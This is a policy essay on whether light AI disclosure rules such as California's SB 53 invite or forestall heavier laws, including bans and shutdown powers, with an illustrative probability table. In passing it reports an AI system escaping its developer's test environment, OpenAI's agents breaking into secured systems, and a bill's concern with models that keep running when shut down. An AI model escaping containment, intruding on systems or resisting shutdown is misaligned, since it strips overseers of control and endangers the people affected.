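Opponents of a light rule often fear the heavier rules that may follow more than the rule itself, and they can point to a good deal from the past year. California required disclosure in September 2025, and Illinois added audits in 2026. In July, H.R. 9925 proposed licensed verifiers and emergency orders. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a new safety agency.

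Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several more proposals. One would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Another, which Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce, would prohibit models capable of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

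The sequence looks less like steady growth if it starts with SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have imposed audits and a shutdown duty and allowed court orders before any harm occurred, but Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one, and the EU postponed its heaviest duties. CSIS concludes that the heaviest American state proposals on frontier models failed while more modest ones became law. The emergency orders and the bans have been proposed in bills but not enacted.

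Events also explain the recent tightening better than SB 53 does. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support federal legislation. In the announcement from Trahan's office, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment. Both would have worried Congress even if California had never passed a law.

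Light rules make heavier ones easier to write, though. Bullock found that the June draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word. Once an agency collects frameworks and incident reports, a legislator who wants audits only has to add a section. H.R. 9925 partly limits this growth by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The minimum requirements for frameworks have no such limit, and the Under Secretary would review them every year.

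Some supporters of light rules also want heavier ones. Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills and has just won a seat in Congress, proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. But he sought a heavy rule before settling for the lighter SB 53, so SB 53 is very unlikely to be why he wants heavier rules.

### Does a light rule prevent a harsher one?

Defenders of light rules predict the opposite. They expect a disaster to produce a panicked and much harsher law, and they think a moderate law passed in advance would either prevent the disaster or give the government a measured way to respond.

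The incidents of 2026 were a partial test, since nobody died. SB 53, a disclosure law, was in force but didn't prevent them. It didn't satisfy the people they alarmed either, and was never likely to, because it didn't even require OpenAI to report the attack by its agents. California sued OpenAI, and members of Congress proposed bans. The Sanders and Casar bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems, which OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated, and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down.

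The June directive against Anthropic is better evidence for the defenders. Washington had no AI safety statute to use, and its first compulsory action against a frontier model was sudden and blunt. If a federal law had authorized narrower orders, officials might have issued one. This is a much stronger argument for a law with a workable emergency procedure than for one that only requires companies to publish documents.

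Both predictions can be partly right, in which case whether a light rule makes a heavy one more likely overall depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose that without a light rule, the chance of a heavy one is 80% after a disaster and 10% otherwise. Suppose a light rule changes these figures to 60% and 15%, because it calms the reaction to a disaster but makes it easier for rules to grow heavier gradually.

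| Chance of a disaster | Chance of a heavy rule without a light one | With a light one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 19.5% |
| 20% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 37.5% |

All of these numbers are invented, but they show why a company might oppose a light rule that would cost it almost nothing if it thinks a disaster is unlikely, and support the same rule out of self-interest if it thinks one is likely. The table assumes that the light rule has no effect on the chance of disaster. If that chance is 10%, the rule would have to cut it to about 4% to make up for the easier growth into a heavier rule, and nothing in SB 53's first year suggests an effect that large.

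The calculation also treats every heavy rule as a loss. If an AI system helped someone kill thousands of people, a law that delayed the next model by three months for testing might well be worth the delay. The better reason not to write that law in the week after the disaster is that Congress would have little time to find out which tests would help.
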